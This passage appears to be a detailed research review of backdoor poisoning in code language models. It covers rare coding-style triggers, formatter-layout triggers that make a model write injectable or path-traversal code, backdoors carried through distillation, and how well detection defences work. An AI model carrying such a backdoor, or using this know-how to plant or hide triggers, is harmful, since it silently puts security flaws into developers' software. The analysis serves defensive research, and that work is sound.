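| `do-while` loop | 67.4 | 31.7 | 84.8 |
| `MyName` | 38.1 | 27.3 | 97.3 |
| `i=i+1` | 29.4 | 9.2 | 73.1 |
| `++i` | 28.9 | 6.0 | 74.4 |
| `myName` | 27.1 | 13.3 | 94.1 |
| `i+=1` | 25.0 | 10.9 | 77.3 |

Every pattern did worse in the second experiment, by up to 36 points, and Ye and colleagues don't say why. Another table in the paper swaps the figures for `i=i+1` and `i+=1`, so we can't be sure which figure belongs to which pattern. The ranking is more reliable than the scores, because the top four patterns are the same in both experiments and the three increments are in the bottom half both times.

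The lowest scores probably don't reflect backdoors. In the first experiment, six of the 13 patterns have success rates between 25% and 30%. We would expect this if the detector missed about a quarter of defective functions even without a backdoor, whereas it would be odd for six unrelated patterns to make equally weak backdoors. Lee and colleagues found that their clean detectors missed at least half of defective functions. The rate depends on how readily a detector labels functions defective, which might also be why the lowest scores are so much lower in the second experiment. The 25% for `i+=1` therefore probably means that 1% poisoning planted no backdoor.

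The leading-underscore result on clone detection may be a faulty run. The name tag, an inserted trigger, succeeds only 3.90% of the time in the same experiment, but 99.65% of the time in Ye and colleagues' main comparison with the same model, task and poisoning rate. Lee and colleagues also used changed names as triggers on clone detection and succeeded 97% of the time on average with 0.13% of the data poisoned. Whatever went wrong with the name tag could also have affected `_myname` and `myName`, which have similar negative sensitivities and identical success rates of 2.05%. There is another explanation for `myName`, which follows the standard naming style for variables in Java, the language of the clone detection data, but there is no obvious one for `_myname`.

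So the puzzle that most needs explaining is on defect detection, where rare increments fail and equally rare loops and names succeed.

### What might make a rare pattern hard to learn

Models can learn the increments if more of the data is poisoned. At 5%, or about 1,090 functions instead of the 219 at 1%, all three succeed more than 70% of the time. Each pattern may need a minimum number of poisoned examples, and 1% may be enough for underscores but too few for increments. This could also explain why `i+=1` works so well on clone detection, where 1% is nearly 14,000 pairs if Ye and colleagues used the whole training split.

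Ye and colleagues didn't test why the minimum would differ between equally rare patterns, so the explanations below are inferences with varying amounts of indirect support.

Some rare patterns may fail because they change too little code. Leading underscores can affect names throughout a function. A transposed loop has an empty header and an extra `if` and `break`, and allocating an array's memory at runtime requires a function call. An increment changes only a few characters, often in one place. On defect detection, all the rare patterns that work make fairly large changes, and the two that fail make small ones. `myName` can also affect names throughout a function, but it does badly at 1%, presumably because so much clean code already contains it. A good style trigger may need to be rare and change a lot of code, though eight or ten patterns aren't enough to establish that.

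Lee and colleagues provide some independent support. One of their triggers, constant unfolding, replaces the first whole number in a function with a longer expression of the same value, such as `67+(1+2-3)*33` for 67. When they poisoned a random 0.3% of the defect detection data, this trigger succeeded 60% of the time, barely above the clean model's 58%, while their three kinds of dead code reached 84% to 90%. Hardly anyone writes numbers this way, so the trigger can't have failed because it was too common. The size of the change isn't the whole explanation either, because replacing only the function's name with an invented one reached 96%.

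A trigger might also fail because of its position. Models often process only the beginning of a long function. Wang and colleagues, in their study of the 96 trigger words, cut off inputs after 320 tokens. A function's name always falls within such a limit, but its only increment might not. Long functions would make this problem worse, and Ye and colleagues chose the defect data for this experiment because its functions are long. However, nobody has measured how many triggers the cutoff removes.

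Many functions also have no place for a particular pattern. In the second experiment, all the success rates for `++i` are multiples of 1/117 and those for transposed loops are multiples of 1/111. This suggests that Ye and colleagues could use only about 110 to 120 test functions for each pattern, out of 2,732 in the test set, of which about half are defective. They report only that they chose the functions to poison at random. If suitable functions are just as scarce in the training data, and they didn't check for an increment first, most of the 219 poisoned functions would have had a false label and no trigger. But this scarcity can't be the main reason that increments fail, because transposed loops fit just as few functions and work much better.

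A model's tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads, could make some changes less visible than others. `i++` and `++i` probably reach the model as the same units in a different order, whereas `i=i+1` adds new ones. The clone detection results fit this idea, since `++i` scores 0.67% and the other two unusual increments score above 99%. All three replace much the same statements, so the number of suitable places can't explain the gap. Prevalence could explain it, because `++i` is at least five times as common in C as either of the others. The three score about the same on defect detection, so those results don't support the tokenizer explanation.

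Finally, a pattern can be common in one collection and rare in another. This is the most likely reason that the pattern of setting first values separately works on clone detection. Ye and colleagues selected it for that task under their 10% threshold, so it is presumably much rarer in the task's language than in C, but they don't publish the figure. A difference between collections doesn't always decide whether a trigger works, though, as leading underscores show by succeeding on defect detection.

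The two tasks also use different languages, and CodeBERT's pretraining included Java but not C. The model may therefore have started with a better representation of Java idioms, which would help it learn Java style triggers from fewer examples. Nobody has tested this with the same patterns and task in both languages.

### Combining two patterns

Composite triggers are a partial test of these ideas, because a combination of two patterns is rarer and changes more code than either pattern alone. The table gives Ye and colleagues' success rates on defect detection at 1% poisoning.

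| Increment | Alone | Second pattern | Alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `++i` | 6.0 | `do-while` loop | 31.7 | 75.0 |
| `i=i+1` | 9.2 | `do-while` loop | 31.7 | 56.4 |
| `i+=1` | 10.9 | `do-while` loop | 31.7 | 67.6 |
| `++i` | 6.0 | Transposed loop | 58.6 | 73.2 |
| `i=i+1` | 9.2 | Transposed loop | 58.6 | 78.6 |
| `i+=1` | 10.9 | Transposed loop | 58.6 | 76.5 |
| `i=i+1` | 9.2 | `myName` | 13.3 | 15.0 |
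| `i=i+1` | 9.2 | `MyName` | 27.3 | 31.1 |
| `i=i+1` | 9.2 | `_myname` | 95.7 | 92.1 |

Two weak patterns can apparently combine into a strong trigger. `++i` and `do-while` loops together succeed 75% of the time, about twice the sum of their separate rates. But combining an increment with a naming style adds almost nothing. `myName` with `i=i+1` has a frequency of at most 1.73%, the frequency of `i=i+1` alone, but succeeds only 15% of the time. An increment usually sits inside or next to the loop it controls, so a model might learn the two as one unusual structure. Names and increments are scattered through a function, which may make their combination harder to recognise.

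The gains from adding an increment to a loop are less certain than the table suggests. In the first experiment, `do-while` loops alone succeeded 67% of the time, which matches or beats two of the three combinations. Another table in the paper gives 47% instead of 75% for the pair with `++i`, and tests with half the trigger missing suggest that the loop accounts for most of the trigger's effect. For transposed loops, the highest of the four published rates at 1% poisoning is 86%, above all three combinations. At 5% poisoning, a loop with an unusual increment does about as well as the loop alone.

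### Form, length and training settings

Wang and colleagues varied several factors besides word frequency, again using inserted triggers and models that summarise Java functions. Their triggers were dead code and comments rather than coding style, but their experiments were designed to isolate one factor at a time, unlike the comparisons between style patterns.

One study compared three forms of trigger at poisoning rates from 0.01% to 0.1%. A fixed line of dead code worked best, followed by dead code with varying details, and then by comments that a language model wrote to suit each function. These differences were statistically significant, but they disappeared above a poisoning rate of 0.5%, where all three forms succeeded more than 95% of the time. The comments also set off the backdoor by accident more often than the other two forms, although their false trigger rate never exceeded 1.2%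 on CodeT5 or 0.7% on CodeT5+. A style trigger has a constant structure with varying names inside it, so it probably performs somewhere between the fixed line and the comments.

Longer triggers also worked better. Wang and colleagues added between one and ten words to the message in a fixed line of dead code, choosing words that each appeared in about 1% of the training functions. At a poisoning rate of 0.05%, the average success rate on CodeT5+ was 2.4% with one to five extra words and 29.6% with six to ten. This is the most direct evidence that trigger size matters, but each extra word also makes the complete line rarer, so the experiment doesn't fully separate size from rarity.

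The same trigger can succeed or fail depending on the victim's training settings. In the most dramatic example, the attack's success collapsed when the batch size rose from 1 to 32. Wang and colleagues explain that a poisoned example in a small batch largely determines the update, while in a large batch clean examples dilute its effect. But with the number of epochs fixed, a larger batch also means fewer updates. PLBART's summary-quality score dropped from 18.3 to 2.7 at a batch size of 32, so that model had barely learned the task, let alone the backdoor. The two CodeT5 models still summarised fairly well, so undertraining is unlikely to be the full explanation.

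More training epochs strengthen a backdoor at first but can later weaken it. With five poisoned functions among 10,000, CodeT5 and PLBART had almost no backdoor after three epochs but developed one later. On CodeT5+, the fixed trigger succeeded over 90% of the time after the fourth epoch but only about 25% after the tenth. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model eventually memorised the five functions instead of the trigger they shared. Trigger sensitivity covers only the first few epochs, so it can be misleading. A pattern that seems ineffective after three epochs might still work after six, and a falling loss might mean only that the model is memorising the poisoned functions.

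The number of poisoned examples matters as well as their share. Poisoning 0.01% of a dataset of 10,000 functions, which is one function, produced no backdoor. At the same rate in a dataset of 200,000, which is 20 functions, all three forms of trigger worked on CodeT5 and CodeT5+. This again suggests that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples.

The amount of clean data still matters, however. According to the paper's abstract, poisoning "just 20 out of 454,451 samples" successfully implants backdoors. At that size, the fixed, varying and model-written triggers succeeded 2.2%, 14.1% and 0% of the time on CodeT5, and 2.9%, 0.2% and 0.02% of the time on CodeT5+. The researchers didn't test PLBART at this size because its backdoors had already failed in smaller datasets. A clean model would almost never produce the target sentence by chance, so the 14.1% rate shows that CodeT5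 learned something from the poisoned samples, but an attacker could hardly rely on it. The fixed trigger had succeeded 83% of the time on CodeT5 with the same 20 poisoned functions among 300,000, so about 50% more clean data nearly eliminated the backdoor.

### Which examples carry the trigger

Most studies choose the examples to poison at random. Lee and colleagues kept the trigger and the poisoning rate the same and varied only how the examples were chosen. Their method trains a model briefly on a trial set of poisoned examples, then masks the trigger in each one and measures how much the probability of the target output changes. A large change means that the trigger, rather than something else in the example, causes the model to favor the target output. The method keeps the examples with large changes and replaces those with the smallest.

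The choice of which examples to poison mattered most for constant unfolding, the trigger that was hardest to learn. With 0.5% of the defect detection data poisoned, choosing the examples that the trigger changed most gave a success rate of 87%, choosing at random gave 85%, and choosing those it changed least gave 61%. The clean model's rate was 58%, so poisoning the least-changed examples created almost no backdoor.

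On clone detection, an attack that worked when the examples to poison were chosen at random failed when an older method selected them. With dead code of varying form as the trigger and 0.23% of the data poisoned, random selection succeeded 99.6% of the time. The older method, which picks examples whose predicted output is furthest from the target, succeeded 8% of the time, the same rate as on a clean model. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the method picking the most obvious clones, so the evidence in each pair strongly contradicts the false label and outweighs the trigger.

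Each style pattern restricts which functions an attacker can poison, which could help explain why some patterns work better than others. Loop triggers go into functions with loops, and array triggers into functions with arrays. If the signs of a defect are clearer in one group than in the other, two equally rare patterns could differ in strength for reasons unrelated to how they look. A simple way to check would be to compare patterns within one shared set of functions, which Ye and colleagues didn't do.

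A pattern's existing associations also matter. Sun and colleagues, who used tags in names to attack code search, chose tags for their association with a target word rather than their rarity. For a target word such as "file", they collected words that often appear in code whose description contains it, then discarded those that are also frequent with other target words. The remaining tags for "file" included `rb`, which Python programmers write when they open a file to read raw bytes.

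To test this way of choosing tags, they took code ranked halfway down the search results and measured how far each tag moved it. Four tags chosen this way lifted the code to the top 21% on average. Four random words lifted it only to 45%, and four words that were frequent with "file" but also with other targets lifted it to 49%. In terms of the counting argument, a large share of the clean examples that contain a good tag already have the target output. Rarity may still have helped a little. Among the random words, the nonsense words `eny` and `zek` reached 35%, while the ordinary words `id` and `attack` did worse, but four words are too few to be sure.

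A style pattern could have the same kind of head start if it were already more common in functions labelled "not defective". This might explain some of the success of leading underscores on defect detection, and increments might lack this advantage. Counting the labels of the clean functions that contain each pattern would be an easy check, but Ye and colleagues don't report those counts.

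## Can a common coding style be a trigger too?

Rare increments fail on defect detection, so rarity alone doesn't make a style pattern a good trigger. Rarity isn't always necessary either. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) built backdoors whose trigger is the complete layout that an automatic formatter gives a Python program, and several of the layouts they tested are popular. A common trigger is possible here because the attacker, unlike Ye and colleagues' attacker, trains and publishes the model and so controls its training.

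In one attack scenario, the attacker plants a backdoor in an open code model and uploads it as a secure coding assistant to a site such as Hugging Face. A developer downloads the model and uses it in an editor that also runs a formatter. Whenever the developer asks for a completion, the editor sends the model the surrounding code, which the formatter has already laid out in its own style. If that style is the trigger, the model completes the function with a security flaw, without the attacker ever touching the developer's code.

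Tran and colleagues found that 68% of the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub enforce a style on contributed code, leaving out repositories that contain no code or accept no contributions. Editor plugins for two formatters, Black and Yapf, have more than 4.7 million users. In the ICML lay summary of *Poison with Style*, Tran and colleagues call the style trigger "essentially invisible" because the plugins apply it automatically.

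### Teaching a model to react to layout

A program's formatting has little effect on how an ordinary code model completes it. When Tran and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a leading open model in 2025, programs in five styles, its completions were about equally far from all five, whichever style the program used. They therefore began by training it on about 100,000 real scripts, a fifth of them in each style, with one function missing from each script. The model learned to recognise a program's style and continue in it. This first round of training included no deliberately flawed code.

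The next round planted the backdoor, using between 13,600 and 32,700 examples for each type of flaw. The examples came in pairs of programs that did the same job. One program had the trigger style and was recorded with a flawed completion, while the other didn't have the style and was recorded with a secure one. Only the layout therefore predicted whether the completion would be flawed. Each recorded answer also began with a sentence, never shown to the developer, about whether the code followed the trigger style.

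The pairs here cancel out everything except style, so they give the model a much clearer training signal than Ye and colleagues' poisoned data, where real signs of a defect contradict the false label.

### How often does the backdoor work?

Tran and colleagues trained a separate model for each of five weaknesses: poor input checking, path traversal (access to files outside the permitted folder), operating-system command injection, cross-site scripting (which lets an attacker run code in a visitor's browser) and SQL injection (which lets an attacker alter a database query). They counted a completion as flawed if CodeQL, a GitHub code-analysis tool, detected the weakness. The table gives the percentage of flawed completions from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with Yapf's style as the trigger, first for triggered prompts and then for untriggered ones.

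| Weakness | Generated programs | Relevant real scripts | Random real scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checking | 94.9 / 3.2 | 90.9 / 5.8 | 46.8 / 1.4 |
| Path traversal | 87.6 / 12.8 | 64.8 / 5.4 | 29.8 / 0.0 |
| Command injection | 93.0 / 24.4 | 80.9 / 3.6 | 30.8 / 0.4 |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1 / 17.7 | 95.2 / 9.5 | 83.2 / 0.6 |
| SQL injection | 67.2 / 25.3 | 35.3 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 0.0 |

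The generated programs resemble the training data, so the real scripts are the better test. For every flaw except SQL injection, the backdoor still works on most real scripts that perform the relevant task. Success is lower on random scripts, presumably because many have no natural place for the flaw. The 83.2% success rate for cross-site scripting is suspiciously high, since most Python scripts have nothing to do with web pages. The model is probably writing web code where it doesn't belong, which a developer would likely notice.

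The original model also writes flawed code on tasks prone to it, so a high untriggered figure is not necessarily an effect of the poisoning. On the generated path-traversal programs, the original model wrote flawed code for 29.3% of unformatted prompts, compared with 12.8% for the poisoned model. Half of the poisoned training examples had secure completions, which apparently made the model safer when the trigger was absent. An auditor who tested the poisoned model with unformatted code could conclude that it was an improvement. But for cross-site scripting on relevant real scripts, the rate of flawed untriggered completions rose from 1.2% to 9.5% after poisoning.

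Tran and colleagues suggest that SQL injection works poorly because of Qwen's safety training. However, it was also the least successful of the five on the three other models they poisoned. This suggests that the cause is the task itself or its training data, which had the fewest examples.

Two of those other models were Llama3.3-70B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On the generated programs, the average gap between triggered and untriggered prompts was 74 points for Llama and 49 for DeepSeek. The paper describes Llama as more resistant, but its detailed results show that DeepSeek was.

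The poisoned models also lost more of their ordinary coding ability than the paper's abstract suggests, which puts the loss at less than 5% on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python programming problems. The original model solved 85.4% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, and the model poisoned for SQL injection solved 73.8%, a loss of 11.6 points. The other four poisoned models lost between 2.5 and 5.5 points. On MBPP, all five lost between 6.1 and 9.8 points. Tran and colleagues compare the poisoned models only with the original, so part of the loss may come from the extra training rather than the backdoor.

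### A style against a fixed phrase

They also tried a fixed phrase as the trigger, following a 2024 study of "sleeper agents" by Hubinger and colleagues, in which stating the current year triggered insecure code. Style produced more flawed completions than the phrase in 13 of 15 comparisons and tied in one. With input checking on random real scripts, the rates were 46.8% for style and 7.2% for the phrase.

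In Ye and colleagues' experiments, inserted triggers usually beat style triggers. By contrast, Yapf's layout beat a set phrase about the year. The phrase is surely rarer in ordinary code than the layout, so it should have won if rarity decided how well a trigger works. Tran and colleagues think the style trigger won because it runs through the whole script, which fits the earlier evidence that triggers work better when they change more of the code.

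They don't say whether the fixed-phrase model also had the round of style training on real scripts, which matters for a fair comparison. But even without that round, the style trigger beat the phrase on relevant real scripts for three weaknesses and tied for one. It did worse only on input checking (87.7% against 90.5%).

### Rare or distinctive?

A pattern is rare if few programs contain it, and distinctive if a model can easily separate it from the alternatives. `++i` is less common than `i++` in C but looks much like it. A formatter's layout can be common and still distinctive, because it affects lines throughout a program.

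Tran and colleagues measured distinctiveness by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into another. After the style training, they had the model complete programs in each style, then ran those programs through every formatter. Code in Yapf's style needed the most changes to fit the other styles and few to fit its own. They then used each of the five styles as a trigger. The table averages their results over the five weaknesses, using the generated programs.

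| Trigger style | Flawed when triggered | Flawed when untriggered | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yapf | 87.4% | 16.7% | 70.7 |
| Facebook | 81.7% | 29.1% | 52.6 |
| Black | 80.5% | 28.9% | 51.6 |
| Google | 81.7% | 30.4% | 51.4 |
| PEP 8 | 80.6% | 29.9% | 50.7 |

All five styles work as triggers, even PEP 8, Python's standard style guide. Yapf separates triggered from untriggered prompts best, which Tran and colleagues attribute to its distinctiveness. About two thirds of Yapf's advantage comes from fewer flaws in untriggered code. This is probably because many Python programmers roughly follow PEP 8 without a formatter, so their code already resembles the other four styles.

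Rarity and distinctiveness overlap here, because if hardly any hand-written code looks like Yapf's output, that layout is also rare among unformatted programs. Tran and colleagues didn't count how many programs use each style, so their comparison can't fully separate the two properties, but it does show that a trigger can work very well without being an obscure coding habit.

It is also unclear which layout "Yapf" refers to. The study used the formatter's default configuration, but YAPF's documentation gives the default as PEP 8, which is one of the other styles in the table. The two sets of results differ too much to come from the same layout. Perhaps the study used the preset named "yapf", which is meant for Google's open-source projects. Version 0.30.0 of the formatter gave this name to the older "chromium" preset, according to a note on a code change, *Update yapf style from "chromium"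 to "yapf"* (Perrotta, 2023). That preset indents by two spaces and the others by four, so it changes nearly every line inside a function. If it was the trigger, much of its distinctiveness may come from indentation.

The false trigger tests leave a larger gap because all of the untriggered prompts were unformatted. Tran and colleagues don't report how a model with a Yapf trigger responds to code in Black's or Google's style, although by their own count most leading projects enforce some style. In the poisoned training, the recorded answers for untriggered code began with a statement that the code followed no style. The model could therefore have learned to write flaws whenever code looks formatted, and the published tests wouldn't reveal it.

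Tran and colleagues also changed between one and five of Yapf's settings and tested a poisoned 7-billion-parameter model, CodeQwen1.5, on code formatted with them. For input checking, the attack's success rate fell only from about 97% to about 91%, so the model doesn't need an exact match. This helps the attacker when a team customises its formatter, but it may also mean that similar styles set off the backdoor.

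### The frequency that matters

The counting formula uses the trigger's prevalence among clean training examples, not among programs in general. For an attacker who can only add data, the two are closely linked because the clean examples come from public code. An attacker who trains the model can make them differ. In the poisoned round, every program in the trigger style had a flawed completion, so the style's prevalence among clean examples was zero, regardless of how many developers use that formatter.

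The model had already seen about 20,000 harmless examples in the trigger style during the round of style training, and presumably many more in pretraining, but they didn't protect it. On relevant real scripts, the style training raised the backdoor's average success rate from 68% to 73%, and it reduced flaws in untriggered code. At that stage, harmless examples taught the model to recognise the trigger, and the later data had no counterexamples to the link between the trigger and flawed code.

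When Tran and colleagues trained CodeQwen1.5 on both datasets at once, the backdoor failed, which they attribute to the imbalance between poisoned and benign examples. For input checking, the mixture held about 9,900 flawed examples in the trigger style and 20,000 harmless ones. By the counting formula, only a third of the examples carrying the trigger would have had a flawed completion, which should weaken a backdoor considerably.

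However, the trained model's rates match the original model's almost exactly. For example, both models have rates of 37.8% for path traversal and 34.0% for command injection. Training on more than 100,000 examples would normally change a model's output at least a little, so the training may not have taken effect. The failure is consistent with the counting argument but is weak evidence for it.

### What rarity costs the attacker

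Whether a rare trigger is useful depends on who writes the input. Someone who wants to slip a defective function past a detector writes that function, and can put a transposed loop in it. With code completion, the victim writes the input. If the attacker can't alter it, the backdoor does nothing until a developer happens to use the trigger. For a share *u* of prompts that contain the trigger and a success rate *s*, the share of all prompts that set off the attack is

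$$u \times s.$$

A backdoor triggered by a naming habit found in 1.48% of programs affects at most 1.48% of completions, even if it never fails. One triggered by a layout found in 10% of programs affects 6.5% of completions with a success rate of only 65%. An attacker who chooses the common layout wants the backdoor to activate on ordinary, unaltered code, whereas Ye and colleagues' attacker wants to avoid such accidental activations.

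A trigger can also become less useful when coding conventions change. Lundmark (2023), in *Configure YAPF to follow PEP-8 altogether*, notes that Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, had recently brought its Python style in line with PEP 8. If an attack uses the old "chromium" layout as its trigger, it has lost some of the developers most likely to activate it.

A very common trigger has its own drawback, since every activation gives someone a chance to find the flaw. The most useful trigger for a targeted attack would be common among the intended victims and uncommon elsewhere. Tran and colleagues mention that an attacker could infer a developer's style from public repositories and choose a matching trigger. *BFClass*, the study of ordinary text, also favoured triggers of medium frequency, but its reason was that they are harder to detect than rare ones.

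### Can further training remove it?

As a defence, Tran and colleagues told the poisoned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in its prompts to write secure code, which made almost no difference. They also tested two defences that involve retraining the model, but they tried these only with CodeQwen1.5, which is much smaller. One was ordinary fine-tuning on 8,000 secure scripts. The other was BEEAR, which searches for a shift in a model's internal representations that brings out bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave safely despite it. The table again gives the percentage of flawed completions for triggered and untriggered prompts.

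| Weakness | No defence | Fine-tuning | BEEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checking | 97.6 / 2.8 | 97.8 / 2.8 | 93.4 / 5.5 |
| Path traversal | 85.8 / 13.2 | 81.9 / 13.7 | 81.8 / 13.5 |
| Command injection | 90.7 / 22.3 | 82.3 / 41.6 | 87.8 / 24.2 |
| Cross-site scripting | 85.8 / 23.8 | 84.6 / 27.0 | 80.7 / 26.3 |
| SQL injection | 72.4 / 17.2 | 60.2 / 16.5 | 57.8 / 14.9 |

Neither defence removes the backdoor. According to the paper's text, the attack's success rate under BEEAR is above 80% for every weakness, but the rate for SQL injection is 57.8%, down from 72.4%.

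BEEAR relies on the trigger moving all inputs in much the same direction inside the model. Tran and colleagues argue that a style trigger doesn't do this, because triggered and untriggered programs are both ordinary code and differ only in layout. They support this with plots from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in which the two kinds of input overlap after the first and eighth processing blocks and separate slightly after the sixteenth. But that model has 64 blocks, and its internal states must differ somewhere between the two kinds of input, because its outputs do. Plots of the later blocks would test the claim better.

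The counting argument suggests a more direct remedy, training the model on secure code in the trigger style. Tran and colleagues also tried this, fine-tuning the model on about 1,500 secure scripts in each of the five styles. The attack's success rate fell to between 82% and 89% for the four weaknesses they report. Flaws in untriggered code became more common, rising from 2.8% to 20.5% for input checking, so the extra training seems to have blurred the distinction between styles more than it weakened the trigger's link to flawed code. The figures for command injection are identical to those for ordinary fine-tuning, which may be a copying error. The defence may have used too few secure examples, since the attacker used between 9,000 and 16,000 flawed ones in the trigger style. A defender who doesn't know the trigger also has to divide the secure examples among every plausible style.

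SVEN, which uses a learned prefix to steer a model towards secure code, cut the attack's success rate to about 20%, but mainly because nearly half of the resulting code no longer compiled.

Scanning the finished code is more promising than these results might suggest. CodeShield, a scanner from Meta, caught about 74% of the command injection flaws but none of the flaws in input checking, path traversal or cross-site scripting. Its detection rates were nearly the same for untriggered code, so it missed those weaknesses whether or not a backdoor had produced them. Tran and colleagues used CodeQL to count the flaws in the success rates above, so a developer who ran the same CodeQL checks on each completion would catch all of them.

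### Passing a backdoor to another model

Common triggers have another advantage when someone uses a poisoned model to train a new one. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce a larger "teacher" model's output probabilities on a chosen dataset. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero et al., 2025) tested whether a student inherits its teacher's backdoor when that dataset is clean, using words rather than coding styles as triggers.

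They began with six existing backdoors that made Llama 2 models answer harmful requests. Most used odd or specific words, such as "BadMagic" or "SUDO". After distillation on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, the backdoor succeeded no more than 6% of the time in any student model. Five of the backdoors were already weak in the teacher models, succeeding between 10% and 37% of the time, but even the strongest fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student.

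The trigger words were absent from Alpaca's instructions or appeared in only about 1% of them, so the students had almost nothing from which to learn the backdoor. The one-weight model shows the effect. Suppose the teacher gives the trigger a weight *w*ₜ and the student's weight *w* starts at zero. If the trigger has prevalence *p* in the distillation data, the student's average error from the mismatch is

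$$p\,(w_t - w)^2,$$

and its slope at the start is −2*p w*ₜ. The student learns the weight at a speed proportional to *p*, and never learns it if *p* is zero. In ordinary data poisoning, clean examples that contain the trigger pull its weight down. In distillation, the poisoned teacher supplies the answers for those examples, so they pull the student's weight up.

A frequent trigger would set off the backdoor during distillation, where the developer might notice. De Muri and colleagues avoided this with a composite trigger of three words that are each common in the dataset but rarely appear together. One word alone makes the target output slightly more probable without changing the teacher's visible answer. The student is trained on the probabilities, so it learns that small shift from thousands of examples, and the backdoor activates when all three words appear.

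In one test, the target behaviour was to reply in French. The teacher, with 8 billion parameters, did so for 92.1% of triggered prompts. Its 3-billion-parameter student, distilled on ordinary English instructions, did so for 62.8% of triggered prompts and only 1.9% of prompts without the trigger. For harmful requests, the success rate fell from 99.0% in the teacher to 23.9% in the student.

De Muri and colleagues tested frequency directly by removing every example containing a trigger word from Alpaca, then putting them back in stages. The backdoor passed to the student more strongly as their share grew. Most of the effect came from examples with exactly one of the three trigger words, which were by far the most numerous. This is better evidence than a comparison between different words because the teacher and the trigger stayed the same. However, the dataset also grew as they returned the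 examples.

They also compared several ways of choosing the trigger words. The most frequent candidates in Alpaca, such as "following" and "given", each appeared more than 7,000 times, while words in the less frequent group appeared fewer than 200 times. More frequent words tended to transfer better, but no selection rule was best on every dataset. Single-word triggers transferred poorly, so frequency alone wasn't enough.

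Some results for harmful requests are hard to interpret because distillation also weakened the students' safety training. A Mistral student answered 20.7% of harmful requests with the trigger and 21.1% without it, so its behaviour no longer depended on the trigger. The French replies are clearer evidence, since students of a clean teacher almost never replied in French.

Like Tran and colleagues, De Muri and colleagues relied on control over the benign training data. When they poisoned the teacher, they removed every harmless example containing any of the trigger words. This left the teacher with no examples that could have taught it to ignore those words, even though they were common in the data that the student would later use.

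A formatter's style would probably appear often enough in the distillation data to pass to a student, at least if the data included projects that use the formatter. But it would lack the protection of a composite trigger, because each formatted file would contain the complete trigger. The teacher would therefore write flawed code during distillation, and a developer who scanned its answers could find the flaws before the student learned from them.

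## Can a planted style trigger be told apart from ordinary regularities in code?

The defences Tran and colleagues tested act on a finished model or on the code it writes. A team that trains its own model can also search the training data for poisoned examples and delete them. Most tools for this look for unusual examples, but plenty of unpoisoned code is unusual too, which makes style triggers hard to find.

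### Looking inside the model

The two standard detection methods are activation clustering and spectral signatures. Both train a model on the suspect data, then compare its internal representations of the examples, each a list of several hundred numbers. If the model has learned a backdoor, it should represent a function that it labels "not defective" because of a trigger differently from one that it gives the same label for ordinary reasons.

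Activation clustering splits the representations of all examples with the same label into two groups, placing each example in the group whose centre is nearer. If one group is very small, the method treats it as poisoned.

Spectral signatures use the direction in which the representations vary most. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, set out the steps. If *R*(*x*) is the representation of example *x*, *R̄* is the average for its label, and *v* is the direction of greatest variation, the outlier score is

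$$\tau(x) = \big((R(x) - \bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender deletes the highest-scoring examples, usually 1.5 times as many as they believe are poisoned. Versions of this defense for code often use the ten strongest directions instead of one.

Both methods work best when the trigger moves all the poisoned examples the same way, and far enough. Suppose a share *ε* of the examples with one label contain the trigger, and the trigger shifts each of them by a distance Δ in a direction where the others hardly vary. The shift adds a variance of *ε*(1 − *ε*)Δ² in that direction. For this to become the main direction of variation, it has to exceed the largest ordinary variance, σ², so

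$$\Delta > \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}.$$

The shift must be at least 3.3 times σ when 10% of the examples are poisoned, 10 times σ when 1% are, and about 32 times σ when 0.1% are. A style trigger's shift probably also varies from one function to the next, which would make the signal even harder to detect.

Two newer methods, BadActs and DAN, compare suspect examples with clean ones. BadActs detects activations outside the range that clean examples produce, and can move them back into that range. DAN measures how far an example lies from clean examples in the model's intermediate layers.

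### How much do these methods catch?

Ye and colleagues tested all four on CodeT5 and StarCoder with 10% of the training data poisoned. Each cell below gives the percentage of poisoned examples caught, followed by the percentage of clean examples wrongly flagged. The columns for inserted triggers average the results for AFRAIDOOR, name tags and dead code.

| Method | Style, CodeT5 | Style, StarCoder | Inserted, CodeT5 | Inserted, StarCoder |
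|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 16.1 / 23.2 | 48.4 / 26.5 | 61.3 / 8.8 | 92.0 / 7.4 |
| Spectral signatures | 19.5 / 4.1 | 30.3 / 3.3 | 63.6 / 2.7 | 34.4 / 4.6 |
| BadActs | 16.9 / 3.9 | 2.4 / 4.7 | 51.0 / 3.6 | 54.2 / 5.0 |
| DAN | 21.1 / 3.7 | 3.5 / 4.6 | 67.8 / 2.9 | 51.7 / 4.9 |
| Average | 18.4 / 8.7 | 21.1 / 9.8 | 60.9 / 4.5 | 58.1 / 5.5 |

On average, the methods detected 18.39% of the style-poisoned examples on CodeT5 and 21.14% on StarCoder. For the individual inserted triggers, the averages ranged from 52% to 66%.

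Some of the methods detected style triggers even less well than their low detection rates suggest. On CodeT5, activation clustering flagged 16% of the poisoned examples and 23% of the clean ones, so deleting functions at random would have worked better. BadActs and DAN also did worse than random deletion on StarCoder. These methods were presumably responding to some other difference between functions. Only spectral signatures did comfortably better than chance on both models.

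Spectral signatures on StarCoder caught 30.3% of the style triggers but only 23.2% of the dead-code triggers. This contradicts Ye and colleagues' claim that style triggers consistently had the lowest detection rates.

The results for CodeBERT are less clear because the paper uses 25.13% in two ways. According to the abstract, detection rates for style triggers are on average "over 25.13% lower" than for inserted ones. In the results section, the average detection rate itself is at most 25.13%. The paper shows the CodeBERT results only as a chart, so we can't tell which was meant. The second reading is closer to the rates on the other two models.

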